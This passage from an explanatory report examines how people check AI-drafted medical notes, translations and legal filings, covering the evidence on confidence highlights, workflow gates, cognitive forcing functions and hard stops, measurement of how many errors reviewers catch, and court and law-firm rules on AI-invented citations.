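Villavicencio and colleagues gave eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, to 192 people who had degrees but no medical job. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without confidence marks. The others saw red shading behind uncertain words, a score for each step of the reasoning, or one score for the whole answer. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

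The shading increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. People who saw scores for each step didn't agree more often, but they opened links in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% for those who saw plain answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences, and none of the marks significantly changed how long people took.

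Marks intended to make people more careful had no measurable benefit, and two kinds made people rely more on the AI. This may be because most words in a shaded answer are unshaded, which makes the answer look mostly sound. The marks may also have been inaccurate, because the researchers deliberately used unadjusted scores from current methods, which are often overconfident about wrong answers.

The wording of a confidence mark can affect how well it works. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective.

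Numerical scores have had mixed effects too. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment on breast-cancer diagnosis. When the software showed low confidence, participants agreed with it less and took longer, but their performance didn't change significantly. They performed slightly worse when it showed high confidence, perhaps because they trusted software that was right only about 80% of the time.

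Citations can also reassure professionals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were much more likely to adopt correct advice when it came with a supporting citation, but the share of wrong advice they resisted fell from 92% to 35%.

### Highlights for professional translators

The most useful experiment for judging highlights comes from translation, where professionals routinely correct machine drafts. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, with the English original beside the draft. Six worked without highlights. Three other groups of six saw highlights based on other translators' changes, the translation model's own uncertainty, or a separate checker's predictions.

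The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them. Those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%, with little difference between human-made and automatic highlights.

This is a worthwhile improvement, but it also shows that pointing out an error doesn't ensure that someone will correct it. The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors, and the translators still left 40% uncorrected. One planted error was a removed negation, which in a clinical note could reverse a diagnosis. Half of the translators without highlights corrected it, and no group with highlights did better.

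False alarms may be part of the reason. Translators changed only 20% to 28% of the text the automatic methods highlighted. Several called the highlights a distraction, and most didn't think the highlights had helped them find errors, although the results suggest they had.

No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster. On medical texts, two-thirds of them were slower with highlights than in their own later work without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights. Sarti and colleagues suggest that the medical highlights may have prompted time-consuming checks of terminology. If so, the extra time isn't necessarily a problem, because a highlight on a drug name is supposed to make someone look it up.

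Highlights can save time if they help readers check the answer. In *HoT* (2025), people verified AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions almost 25% faster when highlights showed which facts in the question the answer relied on. The paper also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

### Ten flags in a hundred sentences

Suppose a memo has 100 sentences and five are wrong. A tool flags ten sentences, including three of the wrong ones. Then 30% of the flagged sentences are wrong, compared with about 2% of the other 90. A lawyer with time to check only ten sentences properly could find three errors by checking the flagged ones, whereas ten sentences picked at random would contain half an error on average.

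The lawyer is responsible for the other 90 sentences too. Since each of them really is safer than before, it is reasonable to read them faster, and this could let the remaining two errors through. What the flags achieve depends on how carefully the lawyer would have read without them, as these examples show:

| Reader | Errors caught without flags | With flags, other sentences read as before | With flags, other sentences skipped |
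|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried: catches 40% of errors, or 80% if flagged | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Like Sarti's translators: 44%, or 60% if flagged | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Careful: 80%, or 90% if flagged | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

Flags help hurried readers, even those who read only the flagged passages. Careful readers gain very little from them and lose a lot if they start skipping the unflagged text. A law office that already reviews its memos thoroughly therefore has more to lose from flags than one where people skim.

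Readers probably become less careful with text that a tool hasn't flagged. In the breast-screening experiment described earlier, readers found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without its prompts, but only 39% when they worked with them. If flags had the same effect on memos, a reader who normally caught 71% of errors would have to catch 92% of the flagged ones to find as many errors overall as without flags.

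The translators' results offer a little evidence that highlights don't draw attention away from unflagged errors. The separate checker left three of the planted errors unflagged in both languages. Translators using its highlights corrected one of these less often than the group without highlights (50% against 100%) and two more often (25% against 0%, and 33% against 17%). On average, the two groups did about equally well on these errors. Three errors are far too few to rule out a loss of attention, and one of them was in the same passage as another error that the checker flagged for the Italian group.

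Some translators said they had noticed errors that the highlights missed, and had gone back to checking each sentence. Users of a better tool would rarely see it miss an error, so they might not go back to checking each sentence and might overlook the errors it did miss.

Other experiments suggest that selective marks can improve overall results. In the trial of nudges described earlier, physicians scored higher when they saw ratings of the AI's recommendations along with its general accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. They suggest using software to highlight these inconsistencies, which readers can judge without knowing how the tool calculates its scores.

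On balance, flags seem worth using for professionals who have the source in front of them and have to read the whole text. The evidence doesn't support using them to decide which parts can go unread.

Showing the flags only after a first reading can limit the risk. The hurried reader in the table would catch two errors unaided. On average, the flags would cover 1.8 of the other three errors, and the reader would catch about 1.4 of those, for a total of 3.4. This takes longer, but the flags can't make the first reading less careful if the reader doesn't know where they will be. The key to the shading should also state that nobody has checked the unshaded sentences, unless someone has.

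### Flags for missing facts

Shading can only mark words that are in the text, so it can't mark a fact that the text leaves out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is still the main problem with AI summaries of patients' notes. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could have high confidence scores for every sentence.

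Generating several drafts of the same note might help catch some omissions. If eight of ten drafts mention the allergy and the one on the doctor's screen doesn't, software could flag the allergies heading and show the missing sentence. This would catch only facts that the model sometimes includes. If all ten drafts leave out the allergy, the software would treat their agreement as confidence and flag nothing.

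## When should a system hold a text back until someone has checked it?

A workflow gate is harder to ignore than a label, a citation or a highlight, because nobody can file or send the text until someone has completed a required step. Its effect depends on the step, and people can complete most of these steps without reading the text.

### Six kinds of gate

The table lists the main kinds, from the least strict to the strictest. A reminder is barely a gate, since it doesn't stop anyone.

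| Gate | What passing it proves | How to pass without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to check the draft | The software displayed the reminder | Close it |
| Attestation box, "I have reviewed this note" | A named person accepted responsibility at a certain time | Tick it unread |
| Confirmation of named facts, such as doses | Someone responded to each fact | Click "correct" all the way down |
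| Own judgement before seeing the draft | The person recorded a view first | Type anything, then accept the draft |
| Second reviewer | Two people approved the text | Trust the first reviewer |
| Block on filing or sending | Someone completed the required step before the text went out | Rush the step, or paste the text into another program |

A block can enforce any of the other five, but it is only as reliable as the step it enforces. If that step is a tick box, someone can tick it and release the text without checking it.

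A ticked box can be weak evidence that someone has checked something. Zhao, Schneider and Decker, in *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, examined 93,010 safety alerts that 73 pharmacists overrode in three months. The software offered four reasons for an override, and the pharmacists chose the first listed, "Clinician Reviewed", 89.4% of the time. They added a comment to only 78 of the 6,923 alerts about severe or contraindicated drug interactions.

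Many of the alerts were trivial, so the pharmacists may have been right to dismiss most of them, though Zhao and colleagues didn't assess whether they were. Either way, a later reader can't tell whether "Clinician Reviewed" means that the pharmacist studied the patient's record or just clicked the nearest button. The study suggests more specific options, such as "Discussed with Provider".

Official guidance doesn't settle what a doctor promises by ticking "verified". *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents on AI scribes, found that the documents rely on clinicians to verify notes but define verification differently. One Australian document requires confirmation that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", while Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI content. In the opinion piece *AI in clinical documentation*, the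 physician Castro (2026) argues that clicking "sign" is not authorship and calls for audit trails that show meaningful engagement.

Asking the reviewer about particular facts is more demanding, provided the software asks about the right ones. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* found 19 hallucinations in AI-drafted summaries at a Japanese hospital. Twelve involved context, typically an old test result or assistance level presented as current. Almost half of the 19 concerned physical function. Before releasing these summaries, the software should therefore ask for the latest functional scores and their dates, which a general list of high-risk facts might not include.

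The form of the question probably matters too. A doctor may click to confirm "Allergies: none. Correct?" without checking, but an empty box requires the doctor to enter an answer. The software would have to hide the draft's answer so that the doctor couldn't just copy it.

This kind of gate can catch an omission if the missing fact is on the list. *CARE* (2026) tested a tool for finding less predictable omissions, which flags source sentences that a summary may have wrongly left out. Coverage of the important missing sentences rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this measure counts a sentence as covered if either the clinician or the tool identified it. The share that clinicians identified themselves rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The test included only three clinicians, all of them co-authors.

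A list of items to check won't catch every omission. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a clinician who received a well-written AI discharge summary that listed the new drugs but not the reasons for them. It gave the dose of an anticonvulsant without mentioning whether the patient had had a seizure. A doctor could have confirmed every dose in the summary and still sent it out without the information the next clinician needed.

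A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers miss different errors. If each catches half of the errors, a quarter get through when their misses are unrelated, but as many as half could when both find the same errors difficult. The second reviewer should therefore work from the source, preferably without knowing what the first one concluded.

AI systems are cheap second reviewers, but they tend to miss omissions, and their instructions can make this worse. Fox and colleagues reproduce one prompt in which the AI judge is told to consider "each thing in the note that's worded differently from the transcript", which doesn't cover a fact missing from the note.

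### Making people think first

Designers have tried to make careless approval harder with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an answer. Medicine used checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way before AI.

In the best-known test with AI, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking to request it. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

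| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to engage were right more than three times as often as those who weren't, but still much less often than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing people to engage apparently made them reject some good advice as well as bad.

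The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so there is no sign that recording a judgement first worked better than a short wait. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. The better participants did when the AI was wrong, the less they tended to like and trust the system, which could make such a design hard to sell to a hospital.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with help from a customised GPT-4. One group made their own diagnoses before consulting the AI, while the other could use it from the start. The first group scored 82% and the second 85%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

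Diagnosing first added 57 seconds to an average case of about ten and a half minutes, or 92 seconds after excluding participants who hadn't followed the instructions. Only the 92-second difference was statistically significant. The AI scored close to 90% alone, so the trial mostly shows how physicians use good advice and can't establish whether an independent first judgement helps them catch a bad draft.

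When Everett and colleagues used AI for second opinions, they told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but they saw signs in the transcripts that the answer influenced it anyway. A second reviewer that has to be independent, human or AI, shouldn't receive the first answer.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied AI-assisted writing, which is closer to the review of drafts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, they gave 214 people five AI drafts, along with the AI's plan for each. Three of the drafts had planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some had to do both, and the rest did neither.

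People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. Only the difference between those two groups was significant, so this comparison doesn't show that either kind of question is better than none. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so asking staff which gate they find useful may be a poor way to choose one.

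A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusted for differences between participants, ranks the four groups in the opposite order. In this analysis, people who looked for assumptions were significantly less accurate than people who answered no questions. But the analysis also reverses which tasks were harder, so it may have counted wrong answers as right ones. If it did, the assumption questions improved accuracy. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against them.

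The strongest recent result with professionals is the improvement in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial described earlier. Its design was closer to a reminder than to a strict gate, with a traffic light on each recommendation based on the average rating from three other AI models. A reminder with information about the particular text may therefore be more useful than a stricter gate that gives the reviewer no help.

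Forcing people to engage can also backfire. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles AI plays in human decisions, cites work in which forced engagement may have worsened automation bias. Lack of time is another obstacle to checking. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in AI answers to evidence in research papers, and gave participants about twenty minutes for the tasks. More than half named time as a barrier, and one reported relying on the AI more and checking less because time was short.

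If doctors had to record a full judgement before seeing a draft clinical note, they would have to write the note themselves, which defeats the purpose of the draft. They could instead enter the diagnosis and plan in one line before the draft appears. Software could then flag differences between that line and the draft, but nobody seems to have tested this by planting errors in drafts.

### What hard stops have done in hospitals

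Hospitals have used gates in prescribing software for many years. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* explains the usual terms. A passive alert requires no response, a soft stop lets the user continue after giving a reason, and a hard stop prevents the action or requires someone else to override it.

Hard stops can be very effective. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a nearly hard stop on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians dropped the second drug after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under the usual system. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients were late in receiving a drug they needed, though none of them came to harm.

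The literature review covered by TechTarget found that hard stops outperformed soft ones in three of the four studies that compared them. It also found workarounds. One hospital required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, but they recorded it no more often than before, and some reported avoiding the template. Elsewhere, doctors completed a compulsory pain assessment in the fastest way they could, even if this put contradictory information in the record.

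Most prescribing alerts are easier to override, and doctors usually override them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies, estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so a high override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are ignoring real dangers or dismissing useless warnings.

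Alerts can be worthwhile even if people override most of them. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's healthcare quality agency, found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with such alerts reduces medication errors, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

A gate on AI drafts is harder to make effective than the warfarin alert. The alert appeared only when the software detected a particular dangerous combination, and the doctor could respond by dropping a drug. A gate that appears on every draft doesn't indicate whether a particular draft is faulty. It would also appear far more often than prescribing alerts, which accompany 6% to 8% of orders, according to TechTarget. Clinicians would probably learn to click through it even faster.

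### How much a "reviewed" mark is worth

Suppose a share p of drafts contains a serious error, and reviewers fully correct a share d of those faulty drafts. If they introduce no new errors, the share that still has a serious error after sign-off is:

p(1 − d)

If p = 0.30, 30% of drafts contain a serious error. *One note in three* found verified errors in close to that share of scribe notes, though not all of those errors were serious. If reviewers correct 30% of the faulty drafts, 21 of every 100 signed notes still have a serious error (0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21). If they correct 80%, 6 of every 100 do (0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06).

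| Serious errors in drafts (p) | Corrected by reviewers (d) | Signed texts still faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in 100 | 30% | 21 in 100 |
| 30 in 100 | 80% | 6 in 100 |
| 5 in 100 | No review | 5 in 100 |
| 5 in 100 | 30% | 3.5 in 100 |

The first two clinics would put the same "reviewed" mark on their notes, although a note from the first is three and a half times as likely to contain a serious error. An unreviewed draft from the better tool in the third row is slightly safer than a reviewed note from either clinic. The mark therefore means little to a reader unless someone has measured d, and preferably p as well.

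Published values of d vary widely. The primary care physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients caught about a third of the planted errors. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, d was about 0.88. Speech-recognition errors often produce nonsense, which is easier to notice than a fluent but false sentence, so a clinic shouldn't assume that its reviewers will catch as large a share of the errors in AI drafts.

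### Measuring what reviewers catch

A clinic or law office can measure d most directly by planting errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers correct. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, since a test with only wrong doses would overestimate how well people check. The software must also restore the correct text before anyone can act on a planted error, and staff should know that such tests take place.

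Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully. Small tests are also imprecise. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%.

Blind re-review uses real errors instead. A second clinician compares a random sample of drafts and signed notes with the recordings, without knowing which version is which or who signed it. If 60 of 200 drafts are faulty and 12 are still faulty after signing, d is 80%. Checking only the signed notes would show how many are still faulty, but not how many the review corrected.

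Re-review can overestimate d because the second clinician misses errors too, often the same ones. Suppose the first reviewer corrected the 36 of the 60 faulty drafts that had obvious errors and missed the 24 that had subtle ones, so the true d is 60%. If the second clinician spots 90% of the obvious errors but only 25% of the subtle ones, they will find about 38 faulty drafts and 6 faulty signed notes, and the clinic will calculate d as 84%. Re-review also requires the recordings, which many clinics delete after sign-off.

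Time and edit logs take much less work to collect and cover every text, but they can't give a value for d. Edit counts include changes of style as well as corrections. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports, for example, that clinicians turned paragraphs into lists. Logged time can include time spent on other things, because a note can stay open on the screen while the doctor takes a phone call.

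Logs are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. Most people take well over a minute to read 400 words, so a doctor who signs a 400-word note five seconds after opening it almost certainly hasn't read it. A clinic could use its logs to find notes signed too quickly, then check some of them along with a random sample of the rest.

### Which texts are worth holding back

Holding a text back until someone has checked it makes most sense when an error could do serious harm, the harm would be hard to undo, and many people will rely on the text. A wrong dose in a discharge letter meets the first two conditions, because the patient may take the drug before anyone notices. Clumsy wording meets neither, so the system should require a check of the dose before releasing the letter and leave the style to the doctor.

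Checking a letter template takes the same time whether a hospital sends it to one patient or 5,000, so a second reviewer is easy to justify for a template that many patients will receive. A system needs to hold a lawyer's private notes on a new topic for checking only when the lawyer uses them in advice or a court filing. Some courts require certificates for filings, and evidence reviewers have checkpoints between the stages of a review.

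Holding a text back can also cause harm, as the delayed prescriptions in the Penn trial showed. An emergency department can't wait until evening for a doctor to approve a summary. Urgent texts need to be released before review, with a prominent "not reviewed" mark and a named person who must check them by a set time. Hospitals already handle overnight radiology reports in much this way.

The main objection to holding a text back for review is that the review uses up the time AI was supposed to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work, but reviewing them saved no time because they still had to verify everything. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings from AI-drafted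 replies, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 25 notes would spend almost two hours a day on them. What this achieves depends on p and d, because each review prevents p × d serious errors on average:

- With p = 0.30 and d = 0.8, reviewers prevent one serious error for about every four drafts, or 19 minutes of work.
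- With p = 0.05 and d = 0.3, they prevent one for about every 67 drafts, or five hours of work.

It is reasonable to spend five hours preventing a fatal overdose, but probably not preventing a wrong date in an internal memo. In the second case, a clinic could also try to raise d, for instance by checking a few facts properly instead of skimming the whole note. Spending ten seconds on each of three facts in each of 25 notes would take a doctor twelve and a half minutes a day. The record should then mark only those three facts as checked.

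For some texts, a proper check will take as long as writing them without AI. Using AI saves time on these texts only if nobody checks them properly, so the organisation has to decide whether it would accept them unchecked. If it wouldn't, it may be better off having a person write them.

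## What do courts and law firms require of AI-assisted work?

Courts relied on a form of attestation long before AI. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents, and a judge can punish the lawyer if nobody checked them. Most new rules on AI either restate what a signature already means or require lawyers to state part of it explicitly.

### What a lawyer's signature already promises

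Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that, to the best of their knowledge, their legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule also binds people who represent themselves. It doesn't define a reasonable inquiry, but a lawyer who hadn't opened the cases cited in their brief would struggle to show that they had made one.

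In England and Wales, lawyers' duties when using AI come mostly from their professional codes, which the High Court set out in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, or draft a document containing an argument they don't consider properly arguable. Solicitors have similar duties and remain accountable for work others do for them. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before they advise a client or go to court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it would if they relied on a trainee's work.

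These duties are weaker for omissions. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases likely to affect the outcome, and American lawyers must disclose binding decisions that go against their client. But both duties cover only cases the lawyer knows about. The lawyer with the rent memo doesn't know about the seventh decision because the research tool left it out. A judge could still ask why a reasonable search hadn't found it.

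### Counting invented cases

The best-known breach is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the brief without reading the cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which echoes the wording of Rule 11.

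Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It held 129 cases from 12 countries around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. On 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes, so the total is a poor measure of how lawyers behave. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people who filed invented material had mostly used chatbots. According to the software vendor Vaquill, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October (68%) came from the United States. Charlotin finds US court records easier to get, so this share doesn't show that Americans make the mistake more often.

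British counts are much smaller. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

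These totals can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out fakes that a lawyer removed before filing or that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings involved AI.

The recent fall in cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. The rate per document fell by 59% if people filed twice as many AI-assisted documents in the third quarter as in the first, but rose by 63% if they filed half as many. The fourth quarter's figure, 117 by late November, may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

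Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right about invented citations, but a model that no longer invents them can still misdescribe real cases. Judges are less likely to notice those errors, so fewer of them will reach his database.

### What the new rules ask for

Some courts now require lawyers to disclose AI use, and others ask them to certify their citations. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation by the advisory body for civil justice in England and Wales, quotes or summarises several of these rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes another, a 2026 amendment to one US state's court rules (No. SC2026-0673).

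| Type of rule | Example | What the filer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Northern District of Texas, for briefs | On the first page, that they used generative AI |
| Disclose AI use and certify citations | Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Which parts AI generated, which tool they used and how, and that they verified every citation |
| Certify citations if AI helped | New South Wales, for written submissions | That all authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant |
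| Certify citations | The 2026 state rule | That the authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Certify that AI wasn't used | New South Wales, for affidavits and witness statements | That AI didn't generate the content |
| Reminder of existing duties | Singapore | Nothing, unless the court asks |

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, also restates existing duties. According to a summary by the software vendor Briefpoint, lawyers remain responsible for everything they submit to a court and must carefully review AI output. The opinion is advisory, and the amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task. Other courts have chosen not to adopt a special rule. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate but decided against it.

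The Texas rule gives a judge a reason to be suspicious but doesn't show whether anyone checked the brief. It also depends on lawyers knowing that they used AI, and some don't. The trainee barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI tools, but said she might have unknowingly drawn on AI-written summaries in her web search results. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, which the Guardian understands came from an AI response to an internet search.

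Lawyers in that position could honestly certify that they hadn't used AI, but to certify honestly that every cited case existed, they would have had to look for the cases first. A certificate about citations is therefore more useful if it applies to every filing, whether or not the lawyer thinks AI was involved. The quoted wording of the 2026 state rule doesn't mention AI.

Lawyers can sign such a certificate without checking. But a false one is much easier to expose than a doctor's false statement that they reviewed a note, because the other side's lawyers have the same databases and a strong incentive to check. Advice to a client lacks this safeguard because no opponent reads it.

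Certificates also leave a lot unchecked. The Lexis+ AI answer that relied on the overruled abortion test would have satisfied the state rule because its citation led to a real case. The rent memo would have satisfied all the rules in the table that concern citations. None of these rules requires lawyers to confirm that they searched for decisions against their position.

### Should lawyers have to disclose that they used AI?

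The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that it helps judges and opponents decide which filings to check first. It may also make lawyers pause before they sign. People who represent themselves aren't bound by lawyers' professional duties, so a declaration could at least warn the court that the cases they cite might not exist. The Civil Justice Council saw some merit in this, though it acknowledged that people might ignore the requirement.

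The Council gives several reasons against requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it may soon be hard to tell when and how someone used it. A rule would have to separate spelling correction from drafting, and the Council's working group couldn't agree on where AI research software belonged. Disclosure could prompt more questions for the court and cause delays. Naming the tool might also suggest that it, rather than the lawyer, was responsible for the content.

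Disclosure will also become less informative as more lawyers use AI. Hicks cites a survey from summer 2026 in which 96% of law students working at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If nearly every brief carries the same notice, judges will have little reason to read it. Lawyers who expect the notice to lower a judge's trust in them also have a reason to define "use" narrowly.

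For legal argument, the case against disclosure seems stronger. A judge mostly needs to know whether the cited cases are real and support the argument, and anyone with a legal database can check that without knowing who wrote the brief.

In its final report, published in October 2026, the Council reaches much the same conclusion. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, it makes 15 recommendations and rejects a general duty for lawyers to declare AI use in their written arguments or to name their tools, relying instead on their existing professional responsibility. In its consultation, the Council had proposed that no further rule was needed if the document named the lawyer responsible for it.

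The working group's remit covered lawyers and expert witnesses, but not people who represent themselves, who account for most of the known cases. In its final report, the group asks only that guidance for them be considered urgently.

### Witnesses and experts

Evidence needs different treatment because its value depends on whose words it contains. A judge can't look up what a witness remembers the way they can look up a case. If an AI system changes "I think the car was blue" to "The car was blue", the statement is clearer but overstates how sure the witness was.

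According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the final report recommends that witnesses of fact declare that AI hasn't "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The consultation's version also ruled out using AI to rephrase the evidence. Under the new wording, lawyers have to decide whether a change of style has affected the substance, which is difficult.

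Such a declaration is hard to test without a record of what the witness originally said. The Council's consultation points out that AI-assisted statements could mislead if nobody has to keep notes or recordings of the interview. Courts therefore have the same problem as clinics that delete the recording of a patient's appointment after sign-off.

One of the English cases shows why the source matters. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but dismissed the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence. The Council's recommendations concern civil courts, so its proposed declaration wouldn't have applied to this criminal case.

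Experts can properly use AI, for example to search thousands of documents, so the recommendation is that they disclose its use in enough detail for the court and the other side to test their evidence. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, cited in the consultation, 20% had used AI in that role. At least one English judge has already told experts to be open about using AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). The rest of the proposals must wait for the committee that writes the civil procedure rules.

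### When judges use AI

Judges' offices have made similar mistakes. In July 2025, US federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi each withdrew an order after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that didn't exist. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both orders had gone out without the offices' usual review.

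A judge's signature therefore failed in the same way as a lawyer's. Only junior people knew that AI had been involved, and nothing on the draft indicated it to the judge.

Neals replaced a spoken ban on using AI for research and drafting with a written one. Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft, and his staff attach printed copies of all the cited cases. The copies guard well against invented cases, because staff can't print a decision that doesn't exist. But staff can attach a decision without reading it, and a reviewer can't tell from the copies whether the draft left out a case it should have cited.

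Interim guidance for the US federal courts, also from July 2025, asks judges and staff to verify AI output independently and to consider whether to disclose that they used it. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, allows AI to support judges' decisions but not replace them. The first English guidance for judges, in 2023, said they generally didn't have to describe the research behind a judgment. A losing party may therefore be unable to tell whether AI contributed, although they can appeal if the judgment gets the law wrong.

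### How a memo loses its status inside a firm

Most of a law firm's work never reaches a court, and the work that does has usually passed through several people first. For example, a junior lawyer might use a research tool to produce the rent memo, and a partner might later use the memo in a court filing.

| What happens | What the next reader sees |
|---|---|
| The tool writes the memo under a banner, "AI-generated, verify before use" | A labelled AI draft |
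| The junior lawyer pastes the text into the firm's template, which adds her name, and opens two of the six cases | A memo by a colleague |
| The partner asks whether the cases are all right. She says yes, meaning that they exist | A memo that a colleague has checked |
| The partner improves the wording and copies three paragraphs into the filing | The firm's own legal argument |
| The partner signs the filing | A lawyer's promise that someone made a reasonable inquiry |

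Nobody in this example lies. The banner disappears because it was in the tool's window, not in the text. The partner then reads too much into a vague answer, an easy mistake because a junior lawyer who wrote a memo without AI would have had to read the cases. When the partner signs, nobody has opened four of the six cases or looked for others.

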